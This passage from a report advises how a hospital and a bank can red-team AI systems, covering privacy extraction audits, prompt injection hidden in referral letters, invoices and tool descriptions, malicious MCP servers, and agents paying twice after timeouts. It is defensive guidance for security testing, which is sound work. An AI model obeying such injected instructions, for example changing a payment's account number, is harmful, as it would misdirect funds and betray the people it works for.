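A hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model on patient notes so that it can draft letters for doctors. The model cannot call tools. The worst outcome is that an employee, or someone who steals the weights, recovers a patient's details.

The data rule narrows the choice most. Patient notes and anything derived from them must stay on the hospital's machines unless the receiving firm has a suitable contract, which rules out cloud-only platforms, hosted evaluators and Promptfoo's default mode for tests on the real model. NHI Mgmt Group, drawing on an announcement by the vendor Noma Security, recommends testing sensitive systems inside the environment where they run. Noma has a product to sell, but the advice is sound for patient notes. The tests can use a copy of the model within the hospital's network to avoid disturbing the live one.

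The hospital has to choose its privacy auditor before fine-tuning begins, so it can plant canaries and hold back some patients' notes. PrivacyGuard or Privacy Meter could run the membership tests, and a short script can calculate the chance of extracting the most sensitive notes word for word. garak's replay probes can't replace these tests because they cover only public texts. To test for injected text in referral letters from other clinics, the hospital can use a fixed suite with a local evaluator and accept a loss of a few points in accuracy. It also needs the ordinary checks: scanning the downloaded model file and the dependencies, fuzzing the software that opens letters, and testing who can reach the weights.

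The privacy audit should run after each fine-tuning and before release. The weights don't change between trainings, so repeating the same audit monthly would add little. Another audit makes sense when researchers publish a clearly stronger extraction method. The injection suite should run after every change to the prompts or the serving software.

Doctors have to read a sample of drafts at each release, because a security scanner will pass a fluent letter with no forbidden words even if it leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. Someone with clinical knowledge must also judge whether a reworded passage identifies a patient, which string matching can't do.

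### A bank agent that can start payments

A bank's agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches them with orders and starts payments. An attacker could hide in an invoice an instruction to change the account number, or an outside tool provider could hide one in a tool description. The agent can also fail without an attacker. OWASP recommends testing tool errors and partly completed tasks. For example, a payment service might time out after accepting a payment, and the agent might try again and pay the supplier twice.

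Conventional tests need to show that the payment service itself rejects requests it shouldn't allow. Promptfoo's *MCP Security Testing Guide* includes a setup that sends tool requests directly to the server, without a model, and describes this as essentially API security testing. The bank can use it to check that a forged request can't exceed the payment limit or skip the second approval. Another setup in the guide tests the agent's behaviour by connecting a payment assistant to one legitimate server and one malicious one. The bank needs both, because even a perfectly secured payment service will carry out a permitted payment to the wrong supplier.

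For attacks on the agent, the bank should write its own environment in Inspect or in the style of AgentDojo, with a fake ledger, and script adaptive injections in PyRIT. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cautions that PyRIT-based tests simulate agent memory, roles and permissions rather than enforce them. If a script only tells a model that it is a payments clerk with a limit of €10,000, the test measures how the model plays that part. So the bank's script has to attack a test copy of the real agent, and the evaluator has to read the ledger.

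That rules out relying mainly on scanners that judge only chat answers, and it rules out connecting any automated test to the live payment network. A fixed suite should run at every release, and changes to a tool description count as releases. Adaptive attacks should be run before any change of model or permissions. A full test every year is a sensible minimum, and an EU bank may have to run one anyway under DORA.

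Experienced testers are most valuable here, because the worst attacks may combine several steps that look harmless. The bank also has to test the staff who approve payments. Suppose that poisoned invoices get the agent to propose a wrong payment in 8% of tries, and that the approvers miss 5% of wrong payments. If these errors are independent, 0.4% of the invoices succeed, and an attacker who sends 100 of them has a 33% chance of getting at least one payment. The errors are probably not independent, since an invoice that misleads the agent may also mislead the approver. The bank can measure the staff's miss rate by mixing false payments into a test queue and counting how many they approve.

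### One platform or several tools

CSET concludes that no red-teaming tool suits every case, and the three systems above support this. That conclusion doesn't settle whether a company should buy one broad platform or combine several narrow tools. The CSET and OWASP surveys list products and their features but don't measure which arrangement finds more faults.

In the trial, the two tools together found 35 of the 40 faults, 5 more than the first tool alone. But adding the second tool also means dealing with more false alarms, giving another program access to the system, and managing another set of updates.

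Setup also takes time. Walton recalls that a year earlier, testers had to write adapters before they could point PyRIT or a similar framework at a client's application. He finds this easier now with garak and Augustus, a newer open-source scanner, though still not "point-and-click". Most of the tools have so many dependencies that testers install them in a separate virtual machine or container and copy it for each job. This is one practitioner's experience, in a post about his own tool, but it suggests that a company with few engineers should consider the work of installation and upkeep when choosing a tool.

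A platform reduces that work but doesn't replace skilled people. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compared human-guided attacks with attacks that AI agents ran alone, both against live cybersecurity targets. Both approaches reduced the need for expertise but didn't eliminate it, and the autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity. This evidence is indirect because the guide covers AI used as an attacker, not scanners for language models.

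A platform may also change owners during the contract. OWASP's March announcement lists five former sponsors that larger security companies have bought, including Lakera, now part of Check Point, and Prompt Security, now part of SentinelOne. A buyer should therefore insist on being able to export the attacks and raw answers in a format other tools can read.

The shop needs only one developer's tool and ordinary web tests. The hospital needs several narrow tools, because its data rule excludes most platforms and a general platform may not include a privacy audit. The bank could use a platform for its regression tests and reports, but would still have to build the payment environment itself. In a company with one security engineer, a platform that runs at every release will probably find more vulnerabilities than five tools that nobody has time to update.
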